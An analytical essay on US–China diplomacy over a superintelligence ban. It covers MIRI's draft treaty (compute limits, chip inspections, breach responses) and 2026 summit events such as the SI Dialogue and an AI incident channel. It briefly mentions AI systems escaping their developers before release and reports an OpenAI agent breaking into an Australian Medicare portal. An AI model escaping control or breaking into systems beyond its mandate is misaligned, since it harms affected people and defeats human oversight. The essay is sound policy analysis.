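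### Who benefits from asking

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised an American version of Babic's suspicion, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to go public, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was outcompeting OpenAI. Karpf agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

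Self-interest explains some supporters' behaviour better than others'. If Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI had less reason to want the order frozen, yet Altman supported the slowdown. The July statement also had signatories from several rivals. But all those companies are American, so their agreement is no evidence against Babic's complaint that Americans as a group want to keep their lead. The protesters are in a better position to make the case because they have no models to sell. They had also been marching against these same companies since March, and Trazzi's fear applies to American and Chinese developers alike. A motive for making an argument doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to want someone other than Amodei to write the rules, and a treaty would at least give that job to governments.

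### Trust between the two governments

Several analysts saw distrust as the real obstacle. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also called AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very hard. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, said each country saw the other as the problem. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff", an image that also appeared on one of the placards outside OpenAI.

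Kreps describes something close to the second table, where both players would prefer joint restraint but neither dares to go first. Triolo is more pessimistic. He called any kind of agreement "a long way" off because the two countries had not yet established a baseline on what role government should play, or on which models to test and how.

These analysts' reasons do not rule out starting talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers, in its full headline, not to count the two leaders out. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, wrote that nobody should expect the meeting to produce an AI treaty. It still wanted the two governments to share their worries about losing control of AI models and to begin explicit discussions about how to moderate the speed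 of development. It conceded that lack of trust might make this effort look foolish, but thought it would be far more foolish not to test the opportunity.

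## What a treaty banning superintelligence would have to contain

A single sentence could commit the United States and China to negotiating a ban on superintelligence. Negotiators would then have to agree on what to prohibit, how each country would verify the other's compliance, and what would happen if one violated the treaty. Stop The AI Race does not appear to have drafted a treaty or endorsed anyone else's draft, so its demand leaves these questions open.

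The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out fifteen articles and explains the choices behind each. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its writers admit that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, belonged to Stop The AI Race's March coalition and commented on the draft, but that doesn't commit the group to its text.

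### What to prohibit

A treaty that banned superintelligence itself would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which gives inspectors little they could check. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and training it to find out would be dangerous. PauseAI proposes independent tests for dangerous capabilities before a company may deploy a model, but warns that such tests are not enough on their own. They could also come too late for the danger Trazzi described, because a system able to escape its developers might do so before its release.

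Scher and colleagues therefore add a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would rather limit capability directly, but operations are fairly easy to define and a developer can estimate them in advance. The draft has these thresholds:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
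| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

In the monitored band, a developer must give inspectors access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is treated as trying to build superintelligence, so the parties don't have to argue about intent.

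The 10²⁴ ceiling is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for its R1 model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. Other regulations have set higher thresholds and imposed extra requirements above them rather than a ban. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration later dropped, used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

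A treaty on the draft's terms would immediately stop companies from training new frontier models, long before anyone reached superintelligence, though people could keep using existing ones. This is closer to the pause that Trazzi's group demanded in March than to its later demand for a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and made navies scrap dozens of large warships. Governments that wanted to prohibit only superintelligence could set the ceiling at 10²⁶ or more, which the US and China would probably accept more readily but which would leave a smaller safety margin.

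The draft's third prohibition would require parties to stop research on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. The technical body would decide which restricted research to forbid and which to allow under supervision.

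Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because a limit on compute alone would leave developers free to find ways to get more out of each operation. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, which is a manageable number. But a handful of people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

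An American government would also have to defend the research ban in court. Since 1946, US law has treated certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case. AI research is much more widely known than bomb design was, so a ban on publishing it would face at least as strong a challenge.

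### How long a fixed limit lasts

A compute limit is easier to picture in chips and days. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would then take roughly 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a hundred times as much computing, or 100,000 chips for 29 days or 1,000 chips for almost eight years.

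Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 chips would take 11.7 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. They assume that the chips run at 50% of capacity and use a less precise number format in which they work about twice as fast. A treaty has to specify such details, because a developer could otherwise choose the counting method that gave the lowest total. Under the draft, inspectors would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

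The larger difficulty is that developers need fewer operations every year to reach the same level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. If that continues, the number of operations needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ today will fall as follows.

| | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
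|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 7.9 years | 1.3 years | 80 days | 13 days |

The requirement drops below 10²⁴ operations after a little over two and a half years. Scher and colleagues assume a slower, threefold yearly improvement, at which the drop would take just over four years. At either rate, a fixed limit on operations would permit more capable models over time. At the faster rate, a limit of 10²⁶ would in two years permit a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations to match today.

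If research continues as projected, a small company could by then build a model that now takes a very large data centre, and inspectors would have many more places to watch. A treaty that stopped the research would slow this trend, and a company that matched today's models would not have reached superintelligence.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A treaty that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have let Anthropic build most of that year's models.

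McCandlish drew the same lesson for domestic law, saying that regulators who used only a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models and that such a threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish attributed much of recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI takes on more of the research.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more compute, and that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. The draft's ceiling is still well below 10²⁶, so it would have caught many of these models, but it would not stay effective as long. If a frontier model takes 3 × 10²⁵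 operations today, sixfold yearly progress would bring the compute needed to match it under 10²⁴ in about 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

One remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. To offset sixfold progress a year, the parties would have to cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2.8 × 10²² within two years. Sixteen H100 chips could complete a training run of that size in 50 days. The draft doesn't monitor groups of sixteen H100s, so the parties would also have to start looking for groups smaller than those the draft covers.

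Another remedy is to count more of the work that goes into a model. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that the first stage of training used to account for 90–99% of the training compute, but developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as having one model write training data for another. Regulators often don't count that work. The draft has the same gap, because it defines a "training run" as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and writing data does not adjust any.

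Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would close gaps of this kind by capping all the compute a company spends on improving AI capabilities. Deciding what counts is difficult because a company could relabel its capability research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless work than exempt harmful work. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would also discourage safety research.

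A third approach is to measure the model itself. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought pretraining loss was a good candidate for one such measure. One advantage is that loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit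 and still make its model much more capable.

A treaty between rivals probably still has to rely mainly on limiting compute. Inspectors can count chips, whereas measuring loss would require each country to let the other test its unreleased models. Scher and colleagues use capability tests to support the compute limit. The technical body would examine models trained with permission and recommend lower thresholds if those models were more capable than expected.

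### Declaring and inspecting chips

The draft's inspection rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) defines a cluster as an interconnected collection of AI servers and support equipment. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country must find all clusters above this threshold on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. Countries must update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Companies would still own their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

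Inspectors would then watch what the chips do. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also insist on slow connections between the chips, which would hinder training because it requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

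A country that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country must grant access within 24 hours and can face at most 20 such inspections a year. A serious weakness of the draft is that an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A US–China treaty would be much stronger if it copied this rule.

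Some methods are readier than others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and judged two parts of the job technically feasible today. Inspectors can control chips in declared facilities because, as a last resort, they can cut the power. They can also track new chips because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

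Finding existing chips that someone has hidden is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public sources, had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million to an owner, but inspectors can't locate chips from an owner's name alone. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. By the calculation above, 10,000 chips could finish a 10²⁴ run in under three days, and a site a tenth of that size, which satellites might miss, could do it in a month.

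Inspectors would have to find the smaller sites through sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. The danger from hidden chips would be greatest in the first years and should then shrink, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a treaty that tracked all new ones would cut off replacements.

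Chips that report their own location and use would make inspections less intrusive, but they are not yet secure against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate was published. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart advise governments to start tracking chips before any agreement exists and to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

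Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty, which may be the harder part for the United States and China. The draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but the American and Chinese militaries would each still have to accept some monitoring of their data centres by the other country.

### Who is bound and how others join

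The draft binds states, and each state must stop everyone under its jurisdiction from breaking the limits. The Executive Council can add members, but every member can veto its decisions.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause would probably last a couple of years before a developer in another country did. The two governments could negotiate the first text alone, but they would soon need most other countries to join.

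MIRI's *Summary* compares the draft to the nuclear nonproliferation agreements, which offer similar incentives. Members may buy AI chips and run them under supervision. They would by default refuse to sell AI chips or the machines to make them to non-members, and could add sanctions. These incentives could work well while production depends on companies in so few places. Taiwan complicates this because it makes most of the chips but Beijing does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

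The drawback is that the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone, while countries like France or India could only make recommendations. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons outside it. Adding seats to the Executive Council would make joining more attractive, but each new Council member would also have a veto.

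### What happens on a breach

If the United States suspects a secret training run in China and files a complaint, the draft requires China to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the United States, it can take the matter to the Executive Council, which can order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. But China sits on the council, so it could presumably block a finding against itself, as the United States could if it were accused.

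That leaves the two countries to act on their own evidence, which the draft allows. Each would run its own verification programme with its intelligence services, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. As a last resort, a country could take "protective actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, ranging from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

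Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them, and a promise not to retaliate would not reassure either country much. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers would not count a training run as an armed attack.

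An open breach would also leave little time to respond. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about seven hours, well before its first reply was due, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. Governments could gain time by destroying chips or limiting how many anyone may own. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a rogue state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose useful services that run on the same chips. A milder option is a remote switch that lets each side shut down the other's clusters, though it would need secure chips that do not yet exist.

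The penalty for most breaches would probably be that the other side starts racing again, which would do little to deter a government that thinks it would win.

### Leaving the treaty and lifting the ban

The draft has no expiry date. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control treaties. Unusually, it must also hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during those 12 months. North Korea's case shows why Scher and colleagues want this, since sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it is hard to imagine an American or Chinese president agreeing to this requirement, and even harder to imagine anyone enforcing it against either country.

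The conditions for lifting the ban are deliberately loose. Scher and colleagues suggest that researchers should first have a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Experts should also agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and a globally monitored project should build it. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a shorter version that called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely, along with strong public support. PauseAI goes further and would never allow anyone to train systems that people cannot learn to control.

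Any of these tests would in practice give the United States and China a veto each, because both would have to agree to relax the treaty. A fixed term would avoid a permanent deadlock. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Trump and Xi might find a five-year ban easier to accept, and Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length could reduce the risk substantially. They still want the option of a pause lasting decades, in case alignment proves very hard. But a known end date would give both countries a reason to prepare to race as soon as the ban expired.

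### Tests for a summit result

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. They sketch one possible sequence, which begins with the American and Chinese leaders issuing a joint declaration on responsible AI and promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then set up secure lines of communication and give each other advance notice of large training runs. They negotiate a ban on training above a set limit only after these steps. A summit could therefore bring a treaty closer without meeting the protesters' demand.

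To meet the demand on its weak reading, as a call to open negotiations, a result has to pass four tests:

1. Both governments have accepted the commitment, and it does not rest on one side's account alone.
2. It concerns AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities, and not just "super intelligence" in Washington's sense.
3. The aim is to prohibit the development of such AI, which is more than discussing its risks or adding safeguards.
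4. The two governments undertake to negotiate a legally binding treaty.

A finished ban would need binding force and answers to five further questions:

1. What measurable limit tells a developer when to stop?
2. How does each country declare its chips and let the other check them?
3. What follows a breach, and can the accused country block it?
4. How do other countries join, and what happens to those that refuse?
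5. Who may lift the ban, and on what evidence?

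## Whether AI was on the summit agenda

Presidents rarely open negotiations on a new treaty without preparation, so it matters whether AI was on the agenda for Shenzhen. The best evidence would be a published agenda. Without one, the evidence is what officials told reporters beforehand, the leaders' on-camera remarks at the start of the meeting, and the readout each government issued afterwards.

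Press briefings, opening remarks and readouts are all imperfect evidence of a summit's agenda. Officials who brief reporters are also managing expectations, and may leave out a subject on which they expect no progress. Leaders tend to open with subjects that look good on television. A readout is the best guide to what the leaders discussed, but they may have discussed things nobody had planned, and each government leaves out what it would rather not publicise.

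Neither government appears to have published a list of topics for 19 November. The White House published a schedule that listed a meeting between Trump and Xi that day, followed by three-way talks with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, according to the Indian news agency IANS's report *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026).

The lack of a public list of topics is normal. Aides usually settle the topics in private, and leaders can ignore them. In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev went to Reykjavik for what their governments had called a preparatory meeting, and ended up discussing abolishing all nuclear weapons. But they had two days, while Trump and Xi had about an hour.

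### What began in Beijing in May

Accounts differ on whether the presidents discussed AI at the Beijing summit in May. A Guardian preview of the September meeting, *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), described AI as "surprisingly absent" from the May talks. But on 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry told reporters that the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China.

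Officials on both sides described an agreement to talk, so the presidents very probably discussed AI, though perhaps not for long. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, two days before Guo's account, presented the visit mainly as a source of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. A newspaper could follow that summit closely and still miss a conversation about AI, so the lack of any mention in the November coverage is weak evidence by itself that the subject wasn't discussed.

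The two governments held their first AI dialogue on 14 May 2024, under Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens it to "setting up the table", with readouts from both sides but no major agreements. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed that November, but no second round took place for two years. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of specialists' views on Trump's visit, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the channels the leaders had just announced.

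### Washington in September

AI was on the agenda for the September meeting. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026) reported that Trump posted on Truth Social before the talks on 24 September that SI (superintelligence) would be "a big topic of discussion", but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

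Trump did not explain what he wanted to leave where it was. His mention of the Justice Department suggests that he meant the rules, and that he wanted no new ones because prosecutors could use existing laws against AI companies that misbehaved. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) also took the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. If so, Trump put AI on the agenda to seek agreement that the rules should stay the same.

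Xi's remarks didn't quite match the position Trump had attributed to him. Trump told the press at the White House that he and Xi would discuss security, technology and AI. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which The Business Times read as some openness to setting boundaries. It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed Silicon Valley's warnings about a threat to humanity.

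Xi's more specific proposal during the talks was that the two sides continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and together guard against misuse or malicious use, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story that ChinaTechNews republished. Trazzi fears loss of control more than misuse, so Xi's general remark about human control was closer to the protesters' concern than his proposal was.

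Late that Friday night, the White House published a fact sheet listing two results on AI from the summit, the SI Dialogue and the incident channel. Until then, the summit had seemed to produce nothing on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, described it as ending without a formal AI agreement.

### One agreement in two versions

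The two governments announced these results separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* includes the AI passages from both announcements, which differ in four places.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
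| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The rest is nearly word for word the same, including the purpose of exchanging "views on risks and benefits". Officials probably agreed on the wording together, and each government then adjusted its own copy. The different names matter little in practice, since Washington uses "SI" to mean AI.

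The difference in dates matters more. A session in October would have met the American deadline of "by November", whether that meant before the month began or by its end, but not the Chinese date of "in November". Xinhua repeated the Chinese date in its own announcement, *Urgent* (2026), and wrote of "the next round". The Chinese timetable put the dialogue in the same month as the Shenzhen summit, which gave both governments a reason to hold a session around then or at least to have some progress to report.

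"Next" implies an earlier exchange, although the two sides had only just set up the talks. They may have been counting the presidents' own conversation, or the meetings of the previous weekend, when Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials. If such conversations count as exchanges, almost any contact between officials could satisfy the promise.

In both versions, the governments commit only to exchange views and communicate about incidents, and neither accepts a limit on what its companies may build.

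### The incident channel

The channel is the more concrete of the two results. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people had likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, carried typed messages.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer parallel. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, so officials had some idea of when to send a message. Officials in 2026 had less guidance. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz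 found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. This category is narrower, but each government would still have to decide for itself which incidents qualify.

Governments also have to learn of an incident before they can report it. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). If the portal had been Chinese, a line between Washington and Beijing would have been useless until OpenAI told the US government.

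A call also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

Even so, a working channel could be valuable. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But the channel would not slow AI development.

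The White House also quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His objection would apply to a ban on superintelligence because, although a treaty between two countries is not strictly global governance, the ban would soon need most other countries to join.

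### From Washington to the eve of Shenzhen

In the last days of September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, while a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the new dialogue, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further on 23 October, telling two American visitors that the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This was nearly the opposite of Kratsios's position. Global rules could include a ban on superintelligence, but Wang did not mention one. He wanted rules under which AI would promote prosperity as well as security, so he probably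 meant standards for AI that companies would keep developing.

The most informative American statement came from Bessent, who spoke on 10 November at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes ties between the two countries. He said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the SI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also mentioned the incident channel and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

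Bessent's remarks are the strongest evidence from before the meeting that AI was on the agenda. He was reading from a prepared text, had worked on the incident channel himself, and was about to travel to Shenzhen with Trump. But Reuters was paraphrasing him when it reported that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi could have advanced it by discussing AI for half an hour or by telling their officials to continue the talks.

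It is less clear whether the dialogue had started. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the speech as the Treasury released it, reports that Bessent said the United States had begun the dialogue. The Russian state outlet Sputnik headlined its report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but in the sentence it quoted, Bessent said only that the administration had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report on the same speech, says that the two countries were "currently establishing" it.

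None of these accounts gives a date, place or list of participants for a first session, and Bessent was still expecting the exchange on testing. By 10 November, the two governments had most likely agreed to the dialogue and begun to organise it, but had not yet held the round due that month. Even the plans fell well short of what Amodei had asked for in September. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they included no commitment to slow AI development.

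### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department created another issue for the two presidents to discuss. The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries.

*What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the new rule's two main parts. Companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and data centre operators need one to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The department said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according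 to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

The timing made it likely that AI would come up in some form. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* had "tensions over AI" in its full headline, and its opening lines described tensions over advanced American chips reaching China and over how Trump's cabinet should respond. A dispute over who may use American chips is very different from a discussion of whether anyone should build superintelligence.

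Trump's cabinet was divided over China's access to chips. According to a New York Times report that IANS summarises, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and much of the National Security Council staff favoured broader limits, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pushed for a softer approach. Some supporters of a tough line worried that Trump would reverse the new restrictions or use them to bargain with Xi.

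In theory, such a bargain could have helped the protesters, because Trump could have offered to relax the restrictions in return for a joint limit on development. There is no sign that anyone in either government suggested this.

### What officials told reporters to expect

The officials who briefed reporters talked mostly about trade. They told CNBC that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026), published on the eve of the meeting. Under that agreement, Trump lowered tariffs, and China resumed buying soybeans and paused its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for chips and cars. The truce was due to expire on 10 January. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the "number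 one issue" was what it would take to extend it.

The publicly reported preparations also concerned trade. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a video call in early November between Greer and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Greer pressed for farm purchases and critical minerals, and the Chinese side complained about American trade restrictions. Officials may still have prepared for AI, because Bessent handled both subjects and could have worked on them together.

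On 13 November, officials also told reporters that they did not expect Trump to raise the case of a businesswoman with ties to Jensen Huang, who had resigned as head of Nvidia the day before. American authorities suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing denied. One official said Washington was not ready to share details of a national security investigation with the Chinese, according to Reuters' *Trump not expected to raise Alice Huang case with China's Xi* (2026). The officials were answering a question about the scandal, so their answer does not show whether Trump planned to discuss AI safety.

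The previews discussed a nuclear weapons treaty. The White House said the three-way talks with Putin would focus on nuclear proliferation, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin trilateral meeting at APEC* (2026), an Al Jazeera story. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic arsenals, had lapsed in February, and the story listed a replacement as a top issue for both countries. No comparable preview mentioned an AI treaty, even as something one side might propose.

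Some signs, however, suggested that AI might come up at the summit. The Associated Press reported that questions about how to handle AI loomed over the meeting, and Stan reported that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline. On 18 November, hours before Trump landed, Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen that Asia-Pacific economies should coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy. He spoke proudly of China's many large AI models and the number of households they had reached. He was promoting the technology, and the passages Stan quotes from the speech do not discuss its dangers.

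### What Trump named at the start

Ng quotes neither Trump nor Xi on AI. Trump opened the meeting by saying that he and Xi both wanted oil and gas to keep flowing through the Strait of Hormuz and that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon". He then praised the Board of Trade, which the two governments had set up to negotiate tariff cuts, and said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". Xi spoke about managing differences and keeping relations stable.

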